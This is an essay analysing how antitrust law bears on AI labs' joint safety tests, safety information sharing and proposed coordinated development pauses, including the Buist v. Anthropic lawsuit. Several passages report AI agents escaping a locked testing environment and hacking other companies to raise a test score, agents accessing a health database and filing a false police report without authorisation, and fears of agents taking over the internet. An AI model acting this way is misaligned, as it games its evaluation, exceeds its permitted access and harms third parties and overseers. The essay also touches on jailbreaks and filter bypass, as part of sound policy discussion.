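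All of this is voluntary, and none of it restricts what a company may release. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. A lab could hire one on 31 December and release a model the next day, before the audit is finished.

It is less clear to whom the companies made these promises. They signed at the White House, but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". A plaintiff could argue that six companies, most of which compete to sell models, had made promises to one another with the president as host. As long as the companies promise only to hire people and write standards, that argument would be weak, because the plaintiff would still have to show that customers lost something. The argument would be stronger if the companies agreed on what the "minimum internal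 standards" should contain and agreed not to release models that fell short of them. They should also be careful about sharing an auditor, who would know the plans of several competitors.

The White House's involvement gives the companies some practical protection, because the federal government would look foolish if it sued them for doing what it had asked. Andrew Ferguson, whom Felstead had described in March as the FTC's chair, was among the officials at the December meeting. But truck makers that signed an agreement with California still had to answer to the FTC, and an official's presence at a meeting does not stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

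### Five labs and one test for biological weapons

None of these commitments gave the labs a common test with a common pass mark. Suppose five labs with 90% of the market write one to measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Biologists write 100 tasks and count how often the model gives help that a beginner could not easily find elsewhere. A model passes if it gives such help on 10 tasks or fewer. The test is imperfect, and one harmless model in ten fails it. If each lab finishes four models a year and all 20 are harmless, about two will fail.

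**Publishing the test.** The labs first publish the method and their scores, but keep the tasks secret because good answers would be dangerous. Each lab decides for itself what to do about its score. A lab that scores 15 can delay the model, add a filter, or release it and explain why the score is misleading. The makers of the two harmless models that fail suffer some embarrassment. The published scores mainly inform buyers, and a court would probably accept this arrangement easily, provided other developers can take the test on the same terms. Those developers cannot run the test themselves because the tasks are secret.

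**Certifying models.** Next, the labs could set up a body that gives a seal to every model that passes. The oil industry's equipment monogram is a helpful precedent, because the court allowed the American Petroleum Institute to withhold it from a new kind of rod that customers could still buy. A hospital can decide for itself to use only models with the seal. But if the five labs persuade the big cloud companies not to run models without it, they have done something close to what Radiant Burners alleged when gas distributors refused to supply gas for its burners. The labs would be tempted to do this, since Google both develops models and runs a large cloud business.

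Certification also gives power to whoever interprets the rules. Somebody must decide whether a model with a new filter needs another test, and if that person works for a competitor, they could misuse the seal as the boiler code was misused. A developer whose model wrongly fails now loses the customers who insist on the seal.

Finally, the five labs promise each other not to release any model that fails the test by scoring above 10. The two harmless models that failed now stay off the market altogether. A model that scores 11 also stays off the market, even if its maker wanted to offer it only to a few hundred vetted scientists. An American court might well condemn this promise as an output restriction without weighing its benefits.

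The labs would overstate their case by replying that the test is useless if a company under pressure can ignore the result, because a bad published score would still warn governments and buyers. If they appealed to public safety instead, the courts would probably reject the argument, as they did the engineers'. In Europe the labs could cite the washing-machine agreement, but that agreement promised customers lower electricity bills, and the labs could not promise a similar saving.

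Labs could get some of the benefit with less risk by promising only to run the test and publish the score before each release, then deciding separately whether to release. If the test takes two weeks, the promise delays a release by at most two weeks, and by less if the lab tests while finishing other work. A compulsory waiting period after the test would be harder to defend, because it would look more like the timing agreements that American carmakers had to give up in 1969. Each lab could also announce its own policy of withholding models that fail, as long as it really is free to change that policy.

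The test could harm smaller developers more than the five labs. If it costs $500,000 per model, a company that releases four models a year pays $2 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a lab with sales of $20 billion and 10% for a start-up with sales of $20 million. The start-up may also have no seat on the committee that sets the pass mark. Lower fees for small companies would help, as would a committee on which the five labs could not outvote everyone else.

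Open-weight developers, who let anyone download and modify their models, have a different problem because users can remove any filter the developer supplies. A lab that runs its model on its own computers can keep a filter in place. The model might score 40 without the filter and 4 with it. If the committee tests models with their filters on, the lab's model passes, but an open-weight model with the same underlying abilities may not deserve to pass. If the committee tests them without filters, both fail.

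Safety is a reason to treat the two differently, because a filter that users can delete protects nobody. But if all five labs sell access to closed models, they also gain commercially from a rule that open-weight rivals can't meet, much as the steel companies gained from keeping plastic conduit out of the electrical code. The fairest solution is probably to publish both scores, explain how easily users can remove each safeguard, and let an open-weight developer show that it has removed the dangerous knowledge from the model itself.

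An agreement not to release failing models cannot avoid the problem so easily. If open-weight developers don't join, people can download from them the kind of models the five labs are withholding, so the agreement deprives customers of products without making the public much safer. If the labs respond by getting cloud companies to refuse the outsiders' models, they will be organizing a boycott as well as restricting output.

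## 1921–2026: sharing safety information with competitors

Rivals can weaken competition by exchanging information, without promising anything about prices or output, because competition depends partly on their not knowing each other's plans. Labs that exchange information might therefore face legal trouble even if they don't agree to withhold failing models.

Suppose two companies each sell 1,000 boxes a month at $10, and each box costs $5 to make. If one of them quietly cuts its price to $9 and takes 500 sales from the other, its monthly profit rises from $5,000 to $6,000. If the two companies tell each other every price they quote, the second will match the cut at once, no customers will switch, and the first company's profit will fall to $4,000. So neither company has a reason to charge less than $10, even though they haven't promised each other to keep the price there.

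Release dates work in a similar way. A lab that doesn't know whether its rival will launch in March or December has to hurry. If the rival tells it December, it can take more time, and customers wait longer for both models. An antitrust lawyer would object to this because it reduces the pressure to release quickly, and a safety researcher might welcome it for the same reason.

Section 1 still requires an agreement. A plaintiff can use an exchange of information as evidence of a secret deal on prices or output, or can challenge the agreement to exchange the information. Courts assess the second kind of claim under the rule of reason.

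### Hardwood, maple and cement

In 1918 an association of American hardwood producers started an "open competition plan", which 365 members joined, according to Quimbee's summary of *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States*. They produced a third of the country's hardwood. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1921 opinion in the case describes how they gave each other minute details of their stocks, production, shipments, prices and customers, along with their views on where the market was heading. The association also warned them against producing too much. The Court held that the plan was illegal, although no member had promised to charge a particular price.

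Four years later, makers of maple flooring won a similar case in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. v. United States* (1925). The 22 companies made 70% of such flooring, more than twice the hardwood producers' share of their market. Each week they reported their sales to the association's secretary, who sent back statistics that covered only completed sales and did not name customers. Trade journals that reached at least 90% of buyers printed the figures, and the Commerce Department also received them. The government did not prove any agreement on prices, and members usually charged less than non-members.

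The government argued that the statistics would lead to uniform prices anyway. The association circulated the average cost of each grade of flooring and a booklet of freight rates from Cadillac, Michigan. If a grade cost $80 to make and $10 to ship, any of the 22 members who added 10% profit to the production cost would arrive at the same delivered price, $98, without consulting the others. An earlier version of the association had drawn up a minimum-price plan based on the same 10%. Justice Harlan Stone agreed that the members could have used the figures to fix prices, but he found no evidence that they had.

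When the government sued in March 1923, the association's statistics still used numbers to identify which mill had made each sale. The association improved its position in the case by removing those numbers that July.

On the day it decided *Maple Flooring*, the Court also ruled for 19 cement manufacturers in a case that is closer to what AI labs do. Builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a guaranteed price. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers and, if the price rose, took delivery from all of them. A builder who needed 1,000 barrels might get 3,000 at the old price. The manufacturers told each other about these contracts to catch builders who did this. LexPlug's *Cement Manufacturers Protective Ass'n v. United States*, another case summary, gives the resulting rule that competitors may share information to prevent fraud if they don't agree to use it to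 fix prices or limit production.

### Boxes, plasterboard and salaries

In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), 18 companies that shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the south-eastern United States told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed to keep to those prices. Prices were falling, and new companies kept entering the market. The Supreme Court still ruled against them, because it thought the exchange had slowed the fall in prices. The majority said the case was different from that of the cement makers, who had been protecting themselves against fraud.

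The plasterboard makers in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) telephoned each other to check whether a customer had been offered a lower price. They said they did this to comply with a price discrimination law, which let them give one customer a discount to match a competitor's offer. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the calls for that reason. A law requiring AI labs to manage risks therefore might not protect private calls about a rival's next model. But the Court confirmed that exchanging prices is not illegal per se. It told judges to look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and it considered exchanges of current prices the most dangerous to competition.

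*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied this approach to wages. An Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had held down pay by sharing detailed salary data. The companies employed 80–90% of the industry's managers, professionals and technical staff. Sonia Sotomayor, then a judge on the Second Circuit, let the case proceed even though an outside consultant had compiled the data. She did so because the companies had allegedly shared current salaries and future salary budgets, discussed them at meetings and kept them from employees, who might have used them to ask for higher pay.

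These cases suggest five factors, which can be applied to warnings that labs send each other about attacks on their models:

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | Warnings between AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Technical facts, past costs | Prices, output, future plans | Mostly technical |
| Age | Completed sales | Current or future business | Current, since old warnings are of little use |
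| Level of detail | Averages across many companies | One company or customer | Very specific |
| Who sees it | Customers and the public | Only competitors | Only competitors |
| Market | Many sellers | A few large sellers | A few large sellers |

The labs do worse than the flooring makers on every factor except content. They can't publish and average their information as the flooring makers did in *Maple Flooring*, because publishing a working attack would help attackers and an average of several attacks would be useless. The cement case is a better precedent for them, since competitors there shared current, specific and private information to protect themselves from wrongdoers. That defence works only if the information shared is about the wrongdoers.

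### The rules for sharing cyber threats

The antitrust agencies have accepted this reasoning for cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information. They said they would apply the rule of reason, and that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. The agencies kept the statement in force when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, but it does not bind private plaintiffs.

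The statement also predates modern AI. In February 2026, the agencies requested comments while considering new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, responded that the statement deals with items like IP addresses and the "signatures" that identify malicious software, but does not adequately cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data.

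Congress went further than the agencies in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* provides that private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other investigate or prevent an attack. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* excludes price fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", such as a launch schedule, from this exemption.

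The Act is in force only until 11 December 2026. It originally expired on 30 September 2025 and, after a lapse that autumn, Congress has kept it in force through short extensions in government funding bills. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protection to 2035 through the annual defence bill. If the Act lapses again, companies keep its protection for anything they shared while it was in force.

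The Act's coverage of AI safety work is unclear. It concerns threats to information systems and the data on them, so a warning that hackers are trying to steal a lab's model should qualify. A finding that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus probably doesn't qualify, because the threat is to people. Whether information about jailbreaks qualifies is less clear. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording covers research shared between labs, but thinks it too uncertain to rely on. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI but that Congress should update them.

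Companies have also lost some older guidance that was easier to apply. The agencies' 1990s statements on health care, which other industries also followed, set out a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic combined figures from at least five companies, none of which contributed more than 25%. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. The department was concerned that modern software can extract useful information about rivals even from old or combined data.

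The withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal, and the old conditions are still sensible precautions. They were never much help for urgent warnings, because a lab following them would have to wait three months before mentioning a jailbreak, and attackers could use it in the meantime.

### What the labs share now

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Sharing is voluntary. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried something simpler, giving researchers at the other companies the main lessons from jailbreaks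 published by Anthropic and from OpenAI's reports on misuse.

Felstead noted in 2025 that the public knew very little about how the exchange worked, but the Frontier Model Forum has since released more. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) said that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of the information members receive, including safety testing, better safeguards and incident response. Members may use the information to make their models safer but not, for example, to improve their sales.

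This limit on use is the agreement's best legal feature because it ties the exchange to its purpose, but it is hard to enforce. A researcher who learns that a rival's model can run a cyberattack without human help will still know that when planning the next training run. This makes "capabilities of concern" the riskiest of the three categories, because the capabilities that worry safety teams are often ones customers would pay for. The Forum says its system ensures antitrust compliance, but it has not publicly explained how it keeps a member's product plans out of a report on what an unreleased model can do.

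The May paper also distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting. An incident report normally goes from a company to a public authority after an event serious enough to meet a legal definition. A California law passed in 2025, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, which is to publish anonymous summaries. Reporting to an authority creates much less antitrust risk than telling competitors directly. But the Forum thinks voluntary channels are better for near misses, and warns that companies will share less if sharing might trigger a duty to report.

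In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they would use the Forum to exchange methods of detecting "adversarial distillation", according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article for business customers that cites Bloomberg. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, so these methods have more obvious commercial value than what the labs had shared before. In a memo that month, the White House accused mainly Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and promised to help American companies coordinate against it.

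The cement case supports this exchange, since the labs are protecting themselves against customers who break their terms of service. But distillation also produces cheap competitors. The labs are acting much like the cement makers if they share only the signs of an attack and each decides whom to block. If they keep a common list of banned customers, however, a start-up that one lab wrongly accused could lose access to all three and would have a good argument that the labs had organised a boycott.

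Also in April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft a preview of its Mythos model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the companies were to use it to strengthen their defences. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes a warning from the magazine ProMarket that the coalition "risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act". The project clearly benefits the public, but a software company left out might have to compete with rivals that had already used the model to fix their products. Anthropic could reduce that risk by choosing participants on published criteria, such as how many people rely on their software.

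### Six things a lab might disclose

The right safeguard depends on what the lab is disclosing.

| Information | Why it helps safety | What a rival learns | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability | Other labs can fix the same flaw | How the lab's filters work | Send it at once, but only to security staff |
| A dangerous-capability result | Other labs know what to test for | How good an unreleased model is | Have a third party pass on the warning without the lab's name or score |
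| A mitigation method | Other labs can protect their users too | A technique that may have cost millions to develop | Publish it, or offer it to everyone on equal terms |
| Training compute | It helps predict which capabilities are coming | The cost and scale of the next model | Have a third party publish averages after a delay |
| A release date | Testers and defenders can prepare | Whether it needs to hurry | Tell a government tester or independent evaluator, not rivals |
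| A planned pause | Other labs may feel able to slow down | That it will face less competition | Decide alone and tell the public, not rivals |

Vulnerabilities are the easiest of these to share. Suppose a lab discovers that users can get past its filter by writing requests in a rare language. Other labs' models may well have the same weakness. Their security staff need only the prompts and the fix, so the lab can leave out which customer found the problem and which product it affected. It makes sense to delay the public announcement so that attackers don't learn of the flaw first, but not to delay warning other labs.

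Dangerous-capability results need more care, because the useful information is hard to separate from the commercially sensitive information. If a lab finds that its next model can design a pathogen, the others should check their own models, but they don't need the score or the launch date. Removing the lab's name may not hide its identity, because the Forum has only six members. A third party could instead turn the result into a new test and send it to every member, including the lab that reported the problem. The others would learn what to look for without knowing for certain that any lab had found it.

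Compulsory sharing of mitigation methods could discourage research, as in the carmakers' pollution pact. A voluntary arrangement avoids this if each lab can still use its own method whenever it likes.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, suits aggregation better than the other items. Suppose six labs report their figures to an accountant, who publishes an average of 100 units. A lab that used 50 can work out that the other five averaged 110, but not what any one of them used. If only two labs take part and the average is 80, the lab that used 50 knows that the other used 110. The old safety zone required at least five contributors to prevent this kind of deduction.

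Release dates are useful to people who have to prepare for a new model, such as government testers and companies that run critical software. A rival lab rarely needs the date for safety, unless it is deciding whether to slow down, and that use raises the antitrust problem. Having separate staff receive the dates would not help much. A date is easy to pass on in conversation, and a safety team asking its managers for more testing time would be tempted to mention that the rival's release was months away.

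A planned pause is the hardest case because the safety benefit depends on rivals knowing about it. Each lab might be willing to slow down if it were sure the others would too, but private assurances to that effect would be strong evidence of an agreement to restrict output. Checking that a lab had paused would require it to reveal even more. A public announcement is legally safer, since customers hear it at the same time as rivals and can make other plans.

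A lab may say that it is delaying its next model because of a test result, but if it says that it will delay as long as its rivals do the same, the FTC could treat the statement as an invitation to collude. Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, made a conditional offer of this kind in 2004, when its chief executive said on a conference call with investors that it would stop undercutting its only competitor if the competitor did the same. The FTC brought a case even though it did not claim that the competitor had accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006 by agreeing not to make such offers again.

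## 2023–2026: coordinated pauses and the first lawsuit

Most people who want AI development to slow down have asked the labs to do it together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab stopped. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so the labs would not have known what to do with the extra time.

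Later in 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrower kind of pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. As Felstead describes it, their scheme works like this:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and stop working on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
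5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The open letter would have stopped every lab for a fixed period, whatever its models could do. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, nobody stops until a test finds something dangerous. If one lab's new model proved able to attack a power grid, its rivals would stop work on similar models but could carry on with a small model for customer service. These limits would be easier to defend in court than a six-month halt. The legal difficulty is mostly in the third step, where a lab stops because a competitor's model has failed a test.

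Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could take part voluntarily, with only public pressure to hold them to it. They could sign an agreement with each other. They could all hire the same auditor to test their models and call the pauses. Or a law could require the procedure, which would remove most of the antitrust problem because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

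### From Anthropic's offer to the lawsuit

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The company said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

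On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. It paused its training in response. Also in July, staff at the leading labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them eventually signed. The petition asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development, and blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the labs' failure to slow down on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

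Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He was worried that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and that within 6–12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing AI progress did not mean halting it. He also stressed that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support, including a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

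Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced agreement the same day. On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Four subscribers sued on 18 September.

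### What the subscribers allege

The case is *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone else in the country who does. They ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

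The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, so that anyone can still buy a subscription but gets a worse product than competition would have provided. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs relied on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance.

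The plaintiffs also point out that the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted does not exist, and that neither Congress nor any agency has authorised or ordered a slowdown. They argue that the companies showed they understood the plan as coordination when they asked whether it was lawful, and showed intent when they went ahead anyway.

The first half of this argument is weak, because careful companies ask about the law before they act, and much of what they ask about is legal. Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait is more useful to the plaintiffs. But he made it after welcoming the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, and he was talking about starting "the work of providing this confidence", which might mean tests and standards without any limit on speed.

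The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down independently, asking for regulation or seeking an antitrust exemption, according to *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026). They also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They do not need to, because under the Supreme Court's decision on the engineers' bidding ban, a real danger does not excuse an agreement not to compete.

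Nobody had reported a ruling in the case by early December 2026. The companies will probably argue first that they never agreed to anything.

### How courts infer an agreement

Companies that fix prices rarely put their agreement in writing, so courts have had to decide when similar behaviour is enough to show one. Three Supreme Court cases, two of them about cinemas, set out most of the law.

In 1934 the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they stop cheaper cinemas from showing their best films for less than 25 cents in the evening or as part of a double bill. Each letter listed all eight distributors as addressees, so each knew the others had received the same demand. They largely complied. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors even though there was no evidence that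 they had discussed it. A distributor that imposed the rules alone risked losing business to the others, but all of them could gain by acting together. The rules also broke sharply with past practice. The Court thought it was enough for an agreement that the distributors knew the plan depended on joint action and took part in it.

*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) had the opposite outcome. A new cinema in suburban Baltimore asked the distributors for first-run films, and all of them refused. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Each distributor had a good commercial reason to prefer downtown cinemas, whatever its competitors did, because a suburban one would draw a smaller audience. Similar behaviour by competitors can be evidence of an agreement, but it does not prove one by itself.

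Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand internal documents. In that case, telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the big regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the alleged facts, even if true, were equally consistent with each company deciding separately that expansion wouldn't pay. The plaintiffs had cited a public statement by the chief executive of Qwest, one of the phone companies, who said that competing in a neighbour's territory might make quick money, "but that doesn't make it right". The Court was not persuaded, partly because he had also said that the business model made no sense.

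Public statements were more useful to the passengers who sued Delta and AirTran. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investment analysts that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but was holding back mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had not done so. Delta announced a fee in early November, and AirTran soon matched it. A federal judge in Georgia let the passengers' suit go ahead in 2010. After years of searching the airlines' files, the passengers lost in 2017 because they could not show that the airlines had agreed on the fees rather than decided separately. An appeals court affirmed that ruling in 2018.

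*Buist* could easily end the same way. The subscribers have a fair chance of surviving a motion to dismiss under *Twombly* and seeing the companies' internal messages, but a much smaller chance of winning on the public statements alone.

### Did the labs agree in September?

The subscribers can argue from the labs' own account of the race that a lab that slows down presumably expects the others to follow, since intense pressure stops any lab from slowing down alone. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* were in the same position. Amodei's essay also resembles the Texas manager's letter, because it let every leading lab know what the others were being asked to do. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a cartel also protects companies from the commercial cost of a decision.

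The companies can reply that the alleged agreement had no clear terms. Amodei did not name a training run to cancel or a date by which to slow down. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* received precise demands and carried them out, while the three executives endorsed an idea that Amodei said would need government help. Lehane had confirmed that the companies were talking, but the talks may have been about incidents or tests. He mentioned only Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the evidence against SpaceXAI is weaker.

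The labs can also explain a slowdown without an agreement, as the distributors did in *Theatre Enterprises*. OpenAI paused its training in July because its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Fortune reported a second escape and a second pause in late September. These incidents give OpenAI enough reason to be careful, regardless of what its competitors are doing.

The labs' right to lobby helps them defend the July petition and the parts of Amodei's essay that asked the government to act. But a judge can still admit lobbying as evidence of what the companies were trying to achieve.

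Anthropic said in June that it expected to pause if its competitors verifiably did. This raises a different problem, because the statement is close in form to the offer that led the FTC to bring a case against the coupon publisher Valassis. Anthropic was more tentative than Valassis and was trying to start a public debate, so a case against it would be harder to win. Its lawyers would still have preferred it to ask governments for a pause without mentioning what Anthropic would do if its rivals stopped.

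On balance, the public record shows that the labs wanted to coordinate and had begun to talk, but not yet that they agreed to limit anything.

### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026) wrote in the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei described these measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and rejected a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He asked for limits on speed in an outline for legislation.

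This is a much safer way to slow down than the one he had proposed in September. Anthropic's delay did not depend on what its competitors did, and it told its customers at the same time as its rivals. The subscribers could argue that the company was carrying out the September agreement, and their case would be stronger if OpenAI or Google soon announced a delay of similar length. If the others carried on as before, the delay would look like Anthropic's own choice.

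The delay also weakens the assumption, used by both sides, that no lab can slow down alone without losing its place at the frontier. The labs give this as their reason for needing to coordinate, and the subscribers infer from it that a lab which slows down must have a deal with the others. Anthropic has now shown that a leading lab can wait six weeks without losing its place, though six months might be too long.

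Four campaign groups think the companies have been too careless. Irreplaceable Education Fund, a charity, filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in California in November with Public Citizen and two other groups. They accuse the four *Buist* defendants and Meta of unfair competition, and list incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They want an injunction. If a court ordered each company to test more carefully before release, all five might slow down without any agreement between them.

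### Four ways to design a pause

The designs in this table are adapted from Alaga and Schuett's scheme, with an added shared threshold that each lab applies alone. The assessments are based on American law.

| Design | Is there an agreement between labs? | Likely test | Best justification | Less restrictive alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab pauses alone | No | None | None needed | None needed |
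| Labs share a threshold, and each decides how to respond | Yes, on the threshold | Rule of reason | Buyers can compare models | Publish scores without a threshold |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with one auditor | Depends on whose failure triggers a pause | Rule of reason, or per se if the court finds a pact between labs | A neutral expert checks what buyers can't | Pause only the lab whose model failed |
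| Labs bind each other to pause | Yes | Probably per se | Public safety | Any of the other designs, or a law |

A lab that pauses alone needs no justification under antitrust law, but its pause may do little for safety. Anthropic warned in June that such a pause would mainly change which lab was in front. If the new leader is less careful, the world may be worse off.

Suppose four labs jointly define a score above which a model counts as dangerous, and each decides for itself what to do if its own model exceeds it. This is ordinary standard-setting unless all four always respond the same way, in which case a plaintiff would say they were never really free to choose. It would help the labs in court if one of them had at some point responded differently from the others.

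Felstead considers separate contracts with one auditor more defensible than a direct agreement, but points out that one company's failed test could still hold back another company's products. If each contract instead required a lab to pause only when its own model failed, a careful lab might sign even if nobody else did, because it would get an independent check and something to show its customers. The arrangement would then look much like certification, although the labs would still have to explain why the auditor, and not each lab, should decide whether work stops.

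Suppose instead that a failure at any lab stops all four. Such a contract would make sense for a lab only if the other labs signed too, so a court could treat the four contracts as one agreement between competitors. Antitrust lawyers call this a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, with the auditor as the hub. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court found such a conspiracy among toy makers that had each agreed with the retailer to restrict sales to discount clubs. The toy makers had been reluctant to agree unless their competitors did too, and the retailer had passed assurances between them. An independent auditor would have better motives than a retailer protecting its prices, but the structure would be the same.

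In a **binding mutual pause**, the labs promise each other to stop, so there is clearly an agreement. The labs could argue against the per se rule because it developed for agreements on prices and quantities, and judges have little experience with agreements about the speed of research. The closest American precedent, the 1969 smog case, settled without a ruling on this point, so an AI lab could reasonably ask for the rule of reason. But the European Commission has since treated the German carmakers' limits on technical development as a restriction by object, and an American judge might find its reasoning persuasive.

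Even under the rule of reason, a mutual pause would be hard to defend, because it gives customers no new product of the kind that saved the blanket licence. A judge willing to consider public safety, despite the engineers' case, would ask why the labs had not tried something less restrictive. If they had evidence, the labs could answer that publishing scores had failed to stop a dangerous model. They would also improve their chances by limiting the pause to one capability and having it end automatically after a few months.

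### Why verification helps the plaintiff

A pause, like a cartel, needs ways to detect and respond to cheating. Everyone may do better if everyone complies, but each member does better still by cheating while the others hold back. A lab that secretly trains through a six-month pause gains a six-month lead. If inspectors visit every week and the other labs can restart as soon as a breach is found, cheating gains it about a week, so it has much less reason to try. Anthropic was therefore right to insist on verification.

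But the arrangements that prevent cheating, and so make a pause work, also help establish that the labs had an agreement. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire". The document that defines what triggers the pause supplies the terms of the agreement. Notices sent to the other labs show that everyone knew about it, and inspectors' reports show that they carried it out. A lab that pays a penalty for restarting early can hardly claim that it was free to decide for itself. A well-designed pause would give plaintiffs a contract, whereas those in *Buist* have had to piece together an agreement from an essay and some replies on social media.

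Verification does not make an agreement illegal, though. If a court applied the rule of reason, the same records could help the labs show that the pause had a narrow purpose and ended when it was supposed to. A lab would want those records if it expected to win on the merits. If it expected to lose, it would do better to stay out of the agreement than to run it badly deliberately.

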